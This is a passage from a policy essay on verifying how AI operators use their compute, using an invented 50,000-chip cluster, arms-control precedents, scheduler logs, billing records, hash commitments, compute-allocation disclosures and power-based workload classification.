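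Some use-based proposals also put the burden of proof on the operator. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants to slow it down by regulating what companies do with their compute. Its *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option that would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. A 100% minimum for customers would amount to a pause on training. The operator would have to show that it did enough permitted work, so auditors would not have to find forbidden work.

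The invented operator would fail the 70% test by its own figures. It claims 50 million chip-hours of inference, which is 46% of the 108 million available, or 54% of the hours when it says the chips were working. A rule like this has to specify which total it uses. If the operator met both minimums, it would have 5.4 million chip-hours left every 90 days and would need over three years to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. If it had to meet only the 70% minimum, it would have 32.4 million chip-hours left per period and could train the model in a little over six months.

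The weak point is the definition of an outside customer. A friendly company could rent the chips, generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, with auditors who have about as much access as privileged employees. The auditors would then have to check where the training data came from as well as who used the chips. For the compute set aside for safety research, the group proposes that auditors check whether the company has published its code and results, because it doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. A company that used this compute for other research would then be giving the results to its competitors.

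A rule can also avoid the question by listing every use together. A US order of July 2025 defines a data center project as one that requires more than 100 megawatts of new load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation" (Federal Register, 2025). An operator gains nothing under this definition by moving work between these categories. The invented site would fall outside the definition because it draws around 95 megawatts.

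### The invented cluster and the limit of 10^20

The hypothetical cluster's chips have a combined peak of 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, half the threshold for reporting a cluster under Executive Order 14110. But at 40% utilization the cluster does 1.73 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a training run would pass the order's separate reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP after about 58 days. The operator would have had to report the run but not the cluster. A verifier who used the list of reported clusters to decide where to look for unreported runs would not have visited this one.

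A limit on a cluster's speed does not limit how long it can run. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because so few chips would need about two years to reach their ban at 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. Applying the same two-year test to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, at the invented cluster's 40% utilization, gives a cluster limit of about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. That is around 4,000 of its chips and one twenty-fifth of the limit in the order. A limit this low would close the gap, but it would also cover many more clusters.

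The "theoretical maximum" also depends on how many bits each number has and whether sparsity counts. Scher and colleagues give the H100's 16-bit speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second. Its speeds at other bit widths and with sparsity follow from the manufacturer's data sheet.

| Measure | H100 speed (10^15 operations per second) | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 0.989 | 101,000 |
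| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1.979 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.958 | 25,300 |

Suppose the invented chips behave like H100s and their peak of 10^15 FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers. In 8-bit numbers, the cluster's maximum would be exactly 10^20 FLOP per second. The executive order would apply because it covered clusters with a capacity "of" 10^20. The Bureau's proposal covered only clusters with more than that, so it would not apply until the operator installed one more chip. With sparsity, the maximum would be double the limit. An operator that could train in 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would also reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days instead of 58.

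The Bureau excluded sparsity but named no number format. The phrase "for AI training" presumably refers to the formats that developers train with, but those have been changing, and engineers could reasonably disagree about which one to use. MIRI's draft addresses this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format. The H100 then scores about the same in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, since 989 times 16 is almost equal to 1,979 times 8. An operator could no longer halve its declared capacity by using the data sheet's 16-bit speed instead of its 8-bit speed.

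### Fixing a cluster's use through its network

Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. A verifier could therefore limit the connections between chips so that a cluster could serve customers but not train a large model. The verifier could then check the equipment instead of relying on a claim about its use. MIRI's draft would allow such limits, as well as limits on chips' speed, memory bandwidth and number formats.

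Scher and Thiergart use Llama 3.1 405B as an example. They divide the cluster into pods of 128 H100s, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. In training across pods, each pod usually processes different text and then shares its gradients, the numbers that show how each parameter should change. The model has 405 billion gradients at two bytes each, and every pod has to send and receive the full set about every 6.2 seconds, which takes 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

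For inference, a pod only has to exchange text with the outside. Sixteen H100s can read about 5,000 tokens per second, so 128 could read about 40,000. At 17 bits per token, this is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less than training requires.

The real gap is smaller because researchers have found ways to train over slow connections. Pods can share gradients less often and compress them. Scher and Thiergart allow for a hundredfold reduction from each method, which lowers the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which is enough for inference but would make training about 100 times slower even with both methods.

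These estimates also show that the network condition in Executive Order 14110 would have restricted little. The low-bandwidth kind of training needs about 105 megabits per second between pods, roughly a thousandth of the order's 100 gigabits. An operator could have connected its pods at 90 gigabits per second, argued that each pod was a separate cluster far below the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, and trained across all of them.

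The 1-megabit cap would split the invented cluster into 391 pods, the last only partly filled. A full pod on its own would take about 62 years to do 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could check the equipment occasionally and watch it with cameras, without seeing the operator's code or models. They would also have to rule out hidden connections, perhaps by enclosing the pods to block radio signals.

At 1 megabit per second, copying the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that allows full speed at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could also use that window to share gradients. But a pod would complete about 28,000 training steps between windows at Llama's pace, while the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 steps between exchanges, with some loss of quality in a larger model. Training through the window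 therefore looks impractical for now, but the window seems the part of the scheme most likely to fail as training methods improve.

The cap also doesn't stop an operator from generating training data. If most of the work of training is producing text or rollouts for the model to learn from, slow pods can do that part and send the results to a small, fast cluster elsewhere. The invented operator could run its 35 million chip-hours of data generation under the cap. A harmless service that produces images or video, on the other hand, might need more bandwidth than the cap allows.

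### When an operator must declare a change of use

Repurposing is a change in the declared use of a whole cluster, as when an operator finishes a training run and makes all its chips available to customers. It happens often and is usually innocent. Under a purely capability-based rule, the operator would not have to report it. Under a use-based rule, repurposing can end the operator's duties or create new ones, so the date of the change matters.

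The Bureau's proposal would have required companies to report each quarter what they planned for the next six months, so a notification due on April 15 would have covered plans up to October 15. A cluster would have become reportable when a company acquired, developed or came into possession of it. Converting an existing inference cluster to training would not have counted, so only a training run above 10^26 operations would have triggered a report. A company with the invented cluster could have decided on such a run after April 15, started it on May 1 and finished on June 28, more than two weeks before its next notification was due.

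After filing a report, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing further to report. This is a sensible way to deal with repurposing, because a company that stopped doing large training runs would have stayed in contact with the regulator for almost two years.

MIRI's draft would require states to update their register of chips at least every 90 days, also longer than the 58 days the invented cluster needs. It would compensate by requiring states to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts and to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. It would also bar them from splitting up a cluster to get below the limit, and would count broken or surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The last rule would also be useful for repurposing, because a cluster that an operator has switched to inference could stay on the list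 of capable clusters until someone physically changes it.

### Three arms-control disputes over claimed function

Arms control has dealt for decades with equipment whose owner says it serves a permitted purpose. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles, including the large radars they depended on. Article VI(b), in the copy at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outward. An agreed statement, reproduced by FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), also limited the capability of phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. Their mean power in watts multiplied by their antenna area in square meters could not exceed three million, except for radars that tracked objects in space.

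In 1983 the United States spotted a large phased-array radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern Soviet border (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. President Reagan rejected this explanation in a report to Congress of March 10, 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987), and Soviet officials knew he was right. In an internal note of December 24, 1986, published by George Washington University, the official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty because its antenna faced inward. He added that the Americans had received "numerous explanations" about space. In July 1988 the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert was still giving reporters that explanation (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*).

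Soviet negotiators then offered to repurpose the radar. In September 1988, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze proposed an international space center, with joint visits by experts to look at the equipment. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, two American arms control advisers, Nitze and Timbie, suggested two tests for any such solution. The site had to lose its early-warning capability, and rebuilding that capability had to take as long as the negotiators of 1972 had envisaged. Meeting these tests meant destroying both antennas and their buildings, though the power supply and some support structures might stay.

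In September 1989 Soviet President Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar without conditions, and on October 23 Shevardnadze called it "a clear violation" of the treaty. He said that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The newspaper's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that the work had begun by May 1990.

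An exception based on purpose kept a dispute over a measurable object going for six years. The best evidence was the radar's location and the direction of its antenna, which the Soviet Union could not easily change. Chips have no feature that is as hard to change. The closest equivalent is the network between them, which an operator can replace in far less time than it takes to build a radar.

The second dispute was over equipment that the Soviet Union had openly reassigned. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed on November 19, 1990, limited tanks, armored combat vehicles and artillery pieces between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Soviet military moved three motorized rifle divisions to the naval infantry and coastal defense forces and claimed that their equipment no longer counted toward the limits. FAS's *Over my dead body!* describes the treaty as at an impasse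 by February 14, 1991, when the Soviet Union submitted updated figures. In March a British minister told Parliament that his government did not accept the Soviet claim (Hansard, 1991).

The two sides settled the dispute within four months of the impasse by counting the equipment regardless of what it was called. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), dated June 14, capped coastal defense at 813 tanks, 972 armored combat vehicles and 846 artillery pieces, and naval infantry at 120, 753 and 234 respectively. These obligations were formally outside the treaty, which let the Soviet military keep its legal position. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains that the treaty's consultative group could still deal with disputes about them. The British government concluded in July that the Soviet Union would in practice comply with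 the treaty's limits, according to Hansard (1991).

Moving chip-hours from "training" to "inference that produces training data" is much like moving a tank to the navy. In both cases the two sides may agree on the facts and dispute only the category, and a count that covers both categories can settle the dispute. But unlike a tank, which can still be counted later, a chip-hour is gone once used, so only records or stored measurements can show what it was for.

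The CFE dispute also shows that errors in a verifier's own estimates can account for most of an apparent discrepancy. Western governments had worried about a separate discrepancy in the Soviet figures, which they thought might be 20,000 to 40,000 items. In January 1991, new American intelligence estimates reduced it to probably 2,000 to 3,000.

The third case is a dispute under New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011 and limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. The United States converted 56 submarine missile tubes and 41 B-52H bombers. In February 2018, on the day the limits came into force, Russia's Foreign Ministry objected that it could not confirm that the conversions had worked. It also complained that the United States had relabeled some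 missile silos as training silos, a category the treaty did not contain. The United States maintained that it had complied. The two governments had not publicly resolved the dispute when the treaty expired in February 2026.

This dispute is the closest parallel to repurposing a cluster, because it concerned whether the owner could reverse the change. It arose even though the treaty provided for inspections and there were only about a hundred items. Chips are a harder case because an operator can turn an inference cluster into a training cluster with software alone, so there may be no conversion for an inspector to examine.

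### What would show that a change of use is real

Nitze and Timbie's two tests apply fairly well to clusters. A verifier would ask whether the cluster can still carry out a large training run after the change, and how long the operator would take to restore that ability. If the operator has only changed the software, the cluster fails both tests. A bandwidth cap with a switch passes the first test, but the operator could undo it in minutes. Scher and Thiergart accept that a government that decided to leave an agreement could easily reverse their limits. If the operator removes the fast network equipment and sends it to a site inspectors watch, reversing the change might take weeks, on top of the 58 days the run would need.

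Contracts with customers are weaker evidence. They show that someone intended to use the chips for inference, and they are stronger if the customer is independent and signed before the verifier began asking questions. A contract with a subsidiary shows very little. Even a real contract leaves the operator free to use spare hours for something else. Scheduler logs and bills can help date the change.

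Giving advance notice of a change in a cluster's use takes an honest operator almost no effort, since it presumably plans the change some time ahead. The notice also commits the operator to a date and a use before anyone has found a discrepancy. An operator that first mentions the change when the verifier asks about missing chip-hours could be telling the truth, but it chose its explanation already knowing what gap it had to explain.

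Suppose the invented operator had announced that its cluster would switch to inference on day 30, and that inspectors had seen the bandwidth cap installed that day. Before then the cluster had 36 million chip-hours, enough for 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. A model that used all of them would still have been well short of 10^26 FLOP, provided that it did not exist before the period began. While the cap stayed in place, the verifier would not have to check the other 72 million chip-hours for large training runs. If the counting rule includes generated data, the verifier would have to check those hours for data generation, because another 33.4 million chip-hours of it at 40% utilization would bring such a model to the threshold.

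## Scheduler logs, billing records and other documents

The hypothetical operator has 94.1 million chip-hours to explain and should have records of nearly all of them. A company that shares 50,000 chips among its staff needs software to track who has which ones, and the electricity the chips use is billed. A verifier can ask for these records without installing anything in the data center, so they will often be the first evidence it sees.

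Records are usually good evidence that a job ran on certain chips at certain times. They are weaker evidence of whether the job was training or inference. The job's purpose is even harder to establish, because the verifier mostly has to rely on what the operator's own staff wrote down.

### One entry in a scheduler log

A job scheduler is a program that decides which job runs on which chips. Slurm, a free scheduler common on supercomputers and AI clusters, keeps a database with an entry for every job. An entry from the invented cluster might look like this, slightly simplified:

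| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job ID | 884213 |
| User | kmeyer |
| Account | customer-serving |
| Job name | batch-gen-v6 |
| Nodes | 1,500 |
| Chips | 12,000 |
| Submitted | Day 31, 09:02 |
| Started | Day 31, 09:40 |
| Ended | Day 45, 09:40 |
| State | COMPLETED |

Slurm assigns job IDs in order, so if 884212 is missing, the verifier can ask what happened to that job. There are innocent reasons for a gap, but asking takes little effort.

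The user is the login that submitted the job. Here it seems to belong to a person, whom the verifier could interview. But teams sometimes share a login, and an AI agent may launch jobs under an employee's name.

The account is the budget charged for the job, and the user picks it from the ones available to them. Slurm accepts any text as the job name, whether or not it describes the job.

Nodes are servers, each with eight chips in this case. The job had 12,000 chips for 14 days, or 4.03 million chip-hours, about 8% of what the operator attributes to inference. These lines are the most useful part of the entry because they can conflict with other evidence. For example, the jobs on this cluster can't add up to more than 1.2 million chip-hours a day. But Slurm only records that it reserved the chips, so a job that spent half its time waiting for data would leave the same entry.

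The state shows how the job ended. COMPLETED means that the program finished by itself without reporting an error, which is a little odd here because a service for customers normally runs until someone stops it, and Slurm would then record CANCELLED. A program that generates a large batch of text finishes by itself, so the state fits the job's name better than its account. The operator may have been producing training data, or a customer may have ordered the batch, so the verifier should next ask who received the output.

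No field in a Slurm job record gives the kind of computation. A training run could have the same entry as another kind of job that used the same chips on the same dates, if the user chose the same labels. Administrators can set Slurm to save the script that launched each job, which helps, but the script may only point to code stored elsewhere. Many companies also run their customer services under a different scheduler, often Kubernetes, so even an accurate Slurm log can leave out much of a cluster. The verifier needs the logs of every scheduler and a list of any chips that no scheduler controls.

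### Bills, tickets and checkpoints

Billing records show who paid for which capacity. They are more convincing than a scheduler log when the payer is an outside customer, because the customer has its own copy of the invoice and a bank has a record of the payment.

Suppose the invented operator's customers pay the equivalent of $2 per chip-hour. If the operator claims 50 million chip-hours of inference, it should have $100 million in revenue. But if 35 million of those hours went into generating training data, customers would have paid for only 15 million, or $30 million. The verifier would then know that $70 million was missing, though the operator might have a good explanation, such as free users or employees who use the model to write code. Bills are less useful if customers rent the chips themselves, since they can then use the chips to train models.

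To connect a job to a project, the verifier has to look at documents that staff produce as they work. Many companies manage requests through tickets, which are short entries in a tracking system. A ticket asking for 12,000 chips to write mathematics problems for the next model would be very direct evidence of purpose, because the person who wrote it wanted the chips and probably wasn't thinking about a verifier. Purchase orders can also help. If an operator orders expensive high-speed links for a cluster that it says serves a small chatbot, it should be able to explain why.

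If the operator logs the code version each job used, a verifier can look up the exact program that ran, because version-control software gives each saved state of the code its own identifier.

Checkpoints are good evidence of training. Training jobs save them regularly so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work, while ordinary inference doesn't need them. A checkpoint's size also indicates roughly how large the model is. At two bytes per parameter, a 200-billion-parameter model takes up 400 gigabytes, and a checkpoint that allows training to resume is often several times larger. If the parameters differ between two checkpoints, the operator trained the model in between. A lack of checkpoints is much weaker evidence that no training took place, because operators routinely delete old ones to save space.

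A forger would have to make all these documents agree with each other, and would probably need help from colleagues who might talk. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with potential whistleblowers, and legal protection for them, might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute if the penalties for lying were harsh, though it would still prefer auditors with extensive access. But forgery is getting easier, since a language model could write a year's worth of plausible tickets in an afternoon. That makes records held by other parties more valuable.

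### Records that a cloud provider keeps

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which need usage records to bill them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these companies as record keepers for regulators, much as governments use banks to look for money laundering. A provider could also check its customers' claims and, if necessary, cut off their access. The paper draws on interviews with six commercial providers and on public privacy policies, and finds that much of the data already exists.

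| Record | Does the provider already have it? | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips requested and hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, network traffic and chip activity | Often | By changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | The provider has nothing to check |

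The number of chips requested and the hours used are the hardest details for a customer to falsify. Together they give what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, the most that the customer could have computed. If the invented operator had rented its cluster, its provider could confirm the 108 million chip-hours. But the dispute is only over how the operator divided those hours, which the provider may not know, because customers who rent whole servers often run their own schedulers on them. Bills would be more useful if the operator had rented separate clusters for separate purposes, because tens of thousands of chips on a fast network suggest large-scale training.

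Heim and colleagues propose that customers declare what they intend to do with a large cluster. The provider would compare the declaration with measurements of power, network traffic and chip activity, and investigate when the result was unclear.

A customer could try to avoid this by splitting its work among several providers, as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. To detect this, regulators would need records in a standard format that they could add up. The EU has a further problem because about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest considering a voluntary scheme in which AI developers ask their providers for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. An honest developer would have good reason to take part, and regulators would at least know to look more closely at any that refused.

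The scheme loses much of its value when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, as they are at Google. When they are separate, the provider wants payment for every hour, and the customer doesn't want to pay for hours it never received. Inside one company, the bill is a transfer between departments, so an error costs the company nothing and one executive can have both copies changed. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use as well, which would ensure that records exist but wouldn't make them independent. When a cloud company owns a large stake in its customer, their records are partly independent.

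Some outside records would remain, including the electricity supplier's figures for the site, the chip manufacturer's sales records and customers' payment records. These could confirm the size of the hypothetical cluster and perhaps 15 million chip-hours of customer inference, but they would contain almost no information about the experiments or the failed run.

### Committing to a log before anyone asks

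An operator that keeps its own records can rewrite them when a verifier starts asking questions. Cryptographic hash functions offer a way to prevent this with little computation. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used function SHA-256. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

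Every night, the hypothetical operator would send the verifier the fingerprint of that day's scheduler log. The 90 fingerprints would take up 2,880 bytes, about a page of text, and the verifier could not reconstruct the logs from them. If the verifier later asked for the log from day 31, it would compute the fingerprint of the file it received and compare it with the one sent that night. If someone had since changed "training" to "customer-serving" in the log, the two would not match.

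The operator can also use a Merkle tree to reveal one entry without revealing the others. It computes a fingerprint for each entry, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, which it sends to the verifier. To prove later that job 884213 was in a log of a million entries, it would hand over that entry and about 20 fingerprints. It should add a random number to each entry before computing the fingerprints, because otherwise the verifier could guess the contents of short entries and test its guesses.

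An operator can still make a false entry in the first place. If the user put job 884213 under "customer-serving" to hide its purpose, the fingerprint would preserve the false entry. The fingerprint also would not reveal a job that the operator ran without the scheduler.

The benefit is that a dishonest operator has to lie earlier, before it knows what gap it will have to explain. To take its declared model past the threshold, it would have to mislabel an average of 617,000 chip-hours a day as the work happened. Its later documents and any sensor data would have to match labels it could no longer change.

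### Comparing a model with the chips that trained it

A verifier can also test whether the records of a run fit the model it produced. Erben and colleagues ask for two compute estimates, one from the hardware and one from the parameters and tokens, which the verifier can compare. Suppose the invented operator's declared model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 2.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

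The scheduler log shows 13.9 million chip-hours for the run, or 2.00 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. Real estimates seldom agree this closely, and Erben and colleagues note that honest ones can differ by up to a factor of two. The simple formula usually isn't the cause. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a calculation that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25.

Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The invented operator could not fail that test over this run, because the hardware estimate would have to exceed 2.04 × 10^26 FLOP, and the whole cluster could do only 1.94 × 10^26 in 90 days even at 50% utilization. A tenfold threshold may be reasonable for presuming a violation, but the verifier should start asking questions at a much smaller gap. If the hardware estimate included the 35 million chip-hours used to generate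 training data, it would be 7.04 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3.5 times the estimate from the parameters. The operator could explain the difference honestly, and the verifier would then know about the generated data.

The comparison can't detect fraud, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, because the operator supplies both sets of figures. If the operator had really trained the model on 85 trillion tokens, using 69.4 million chip-hours, it could divide both numbers by five and the two estimates would agree just as well. But it would still have to account for the other 55.5 million chip-hours in the scheduler log. The comparison is therefore much stronger if the verifier has the log for the whole cluster.

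Energy use gives a third estimate. At 1.45 kilowatts per chip, the declared run would have used about 20 gigawatt-hours, and the larger run about 101. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. The electricity supplier's bill would be an independent record, but it covers the whole site, so it can't show how much electricity a single run used.

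For these checks, Erben and colleagues want developers to keep the cluster's specifications for each phase of training, the measured utilization, the duration, the model's architecture and the assumptions behind their estimate. They would accept averages instead of a log for each chip, since in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour. Averages make sense for routine reports, but in an investigation the verifier also needs the individual job entries, because it can't match an average to a ticket or a checkpoint.

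### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, two linked proposals described how a company could report all its compute instead of only selected training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for each purpose and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would check declared uses and look for undeclared ones, much as Baker and colleagues describe. Lifland argues that almost any restriction on AI development needs these checks, since a company could otherwise break it on chips that nobody monitors. That seems right for a training threshold, and the invented cluster is an example.

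Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out the details. Companies would log every workload in a database, with the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time and the following information:

| Workload | Who ran it | What it used | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
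| Inference for customers | The customer's login or access key | Model, tokens and transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference | An access key | Model, tokens and transcript | Whether it feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, tokens and transcript | The workloads it monitors |

The log would leave out transcripts where the company has promised customers not to keep their data.

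The last column, which records whether a job's output feeds into training, is the main improvement on an ordinary scheduler log. For job 884213, a truthful answer there would resolve what the account and job name left unclear. The company still supplies the label, but it is either true or false, while "customer-serving" is more open to argument.

AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the workloads into those that make models more capable and those that don't, which is hard to do for research. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and development, 19% for serving customers, and 4% each for safeguards against misuse and for other research. Another 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds into training, so Dean and Larsen count it toward capabilities, for a total of 66%.

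The same step would change the invented operator's report. Its declared run, experiments and failed run add up to 35% of the cluster's chip-hours. If all the experiments were meant to improve its models and 35 million chip-hours of inference produced training data, the capability share would be 67.5%.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would include the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a disguised project used 10% of the compute in that group, the chance of drawing it at least once would be about 96%:

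1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

A project that used 2% of the compute would have a 45% chance of being drawn in one report and a 97% chance of being drawn at least once in six reports, or about 12 weeks. Splitting the project into smaller pieces wouldn't reduce the chance of drawing at least one of them, though each piece might look more innocent. An auditor would still have to recognize the project from its description.

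A third-party auditor would check each report. At first, companies would publish the reports as part of the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen want to move them as soon as possible to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect this would make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully themselves. They list ways the reporting system could fail, including lies by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. A company might also do capability research on someone else's chips, or classify it as something else, without anyone telling an outright lie. They want the reports to state explicitly that the company does neither.

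### How much an error of 6% could hide

Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional auditing measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They don't think the basic system of logging, classification and auditing is robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would be under so much pressure to cheat. The 6% is an estimate for a system that companies haven't built yet. Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog a day later and wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

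If the figure is right and means 6% of all compute, it would be more than good enough for the invented cluster. The auditors could miss 6.5 million chip-hours every 90 days. At that rate, an operator secretly training a separate model would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and one continuing the declared run would need about two years.

Other rules need more precision. Larsen and Dean estimate the effects of a 15% cap on capability research. A company that reported 15% but used 21% would be using 40% more compute for that research than the cap allowed.

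The same percentage error covers more chips at a larger company. For an operator with a million chips, an error of 6% is 60,000 chips, more than the whole hypothetical cluster. At 40% utilization, those chips could train a model past 10^26 FLOP in 48 days. An auditor of a large company should therefore report the possible error in chip-hours as well as in percent, and compare it with the threshold.

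### Trade secrets and private data

Operators may object to handing over records because they contain secrets. Tickets and code can reveal a company's research methods, and transcripts can contain customers' private conversations. Even a bare scheduler log might let a rival work out when the next model is due. The objection is most serious when one state verifies another's declarations, because the verifier may work for the operator's main competitor.

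Confidentiality is much less of a concern for some records than for others. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can estimate how much compute a customer uses, and probably distinguish large-scale training from inference, without seeing the customer's code or data, though they warn that even technical metadata could expose some details. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware estimates partly because chip counts and utilization are usually less sensitive than a model's architecture. But the least sensitive records also reveal the least about a job's purpose. If a verifier sees only which chips a job used and at what times, it can confirm that the job ran but not who received its output.

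Within one country, the usual way to check confidential records is to show them to an auditor who keeps them secret. The AI Futures Project notes that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has had employee-like access to Anthropic's systems. It also suggests using AI systems as auditors, since their operators can wipe their memories afterward. The company would have to trust that the wipe was complete, and the verifier would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the AI.

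Rival states may not trust any auditor. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a closed computing environment that examines the data and releases only a report in a format both sides have agreed on. Its security would depend on physical monitoring and on repeating computations to cross-check the results. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that such tools are not ready to use.

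Until they are, it is probably most practical to reveal more only when there is a reason to. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the two sides should agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure, ending in a finding of either technical error or malice. Without agreed steps, a cheat could blame every anomaly on a malfunction, or a verifier could treat every malfunction as cheating. For job 884213, the operator might first disclose the chips and times, whose fingerprint the verifier already has. If the "customer-serving" label still looked doubtful, an auditor could read the ticket and the script, and would read the generated text only if they didn't show where that text went.

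## Physical measurements of what chips are doing

The scheduler entry for job 884213 shows 12,000 chips in use for 14 days, under a label that an employee chose. Sensors could supply evidence that doesn't depend on the label. Computation uses electricity, heats the chip and moves data through memory, in patterns that vary with the kind of computation. Inferring the kind of work from such measurements is called workload classification. Most of the evidence on how well this works for AI dates from 2026 and comes from single chips, small servers and simulations.

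### Why training looks different from inference

In each training step, the forward and backward passes multiply large matrices at close to full power. The optimizer update then adjusts each parameter slightly. This takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing, so the chip mostly waits for its memory and draws less current. A recording of the current therefore shows heavy load with a brief dip at the end of each step.

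When many chips train one model, they exchange gradients at every step, and their power draw falls together during each exchange. Published measurements suggest that power drops by about 30% in a cycle of about one second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). If the whole invented cluster trained one model, its power draw might swing by roughly 20 megawatts every second.

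Inference has no backward pass and no optimizer update. The model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Decode strains the chip's memory more than its arithmetic units. Servers add and remove customers' requests at every step, so power draw varies irregularly.

Prefill is the difficult case because it is similar to a forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to separate training from other work by a single measure, arithmetic per byte of memory traffic. Of the 286 non-training set-ups they tested, 101 fell within the range for training. A classifier therefore has to use changes in the measurements over time.

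Training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference, so they also argue that energy use will always reveal training. But a verifier who measures only power doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed. A chip that reads three times as many prompt tokens could use the same energy as one that trains.

### Who controls the sensor

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for power, temperature, memory use and so on. Reading them doesn't slow the chip down and requires no new equipment. But on the operator's own cluster, the operator's software reads the counters and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware prevents this. The chip would have to protect the counters from tampering and sign each reading, and the verifier would need proof that nobody had altered the monitoring program. The counters are more useful to a cloud provider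 that wants to know what its customers are doing, because the provider controls the machines.

If the verifier owns a tamper-proof power sensor, the operator can change its reading only by changing the work the chips do. The sensor might be a probe clamped around a chip's power cable or a meter on the building's supply cable. This requires access to the site, and both sides have to trust the sensor. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for network traffic, in which tamper-evident taps would record random samples of the data that chips send and receive. Both sides would first examine the taps to make sure that they work and do nothing else.

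Some tests also work without trusting the chip or its software. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, sent chips puzzles and timed the answers, which took longer when a chip was also running a language model. They also stored 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's memory and asked for calculations on that data at unpredictable times. If the data was no longer on the chip, perhaps because a large model had replaced it, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. These tests show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but they can't distinguish training from inference. The study gives no error rates, and a chip holding 60 gigabytes of test data has little memory left for useful work.

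| Sensor | What the verifier has to trust | Frequency of readings | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters | The chip and the software that reads it | 1 per second | Up to 8 chips |
| Current probe on one chip | The probe | 200,000 to 10 million per second | 1 chip |
| Power meter for the site | The meter | 2 or more per second | Simulated data center |
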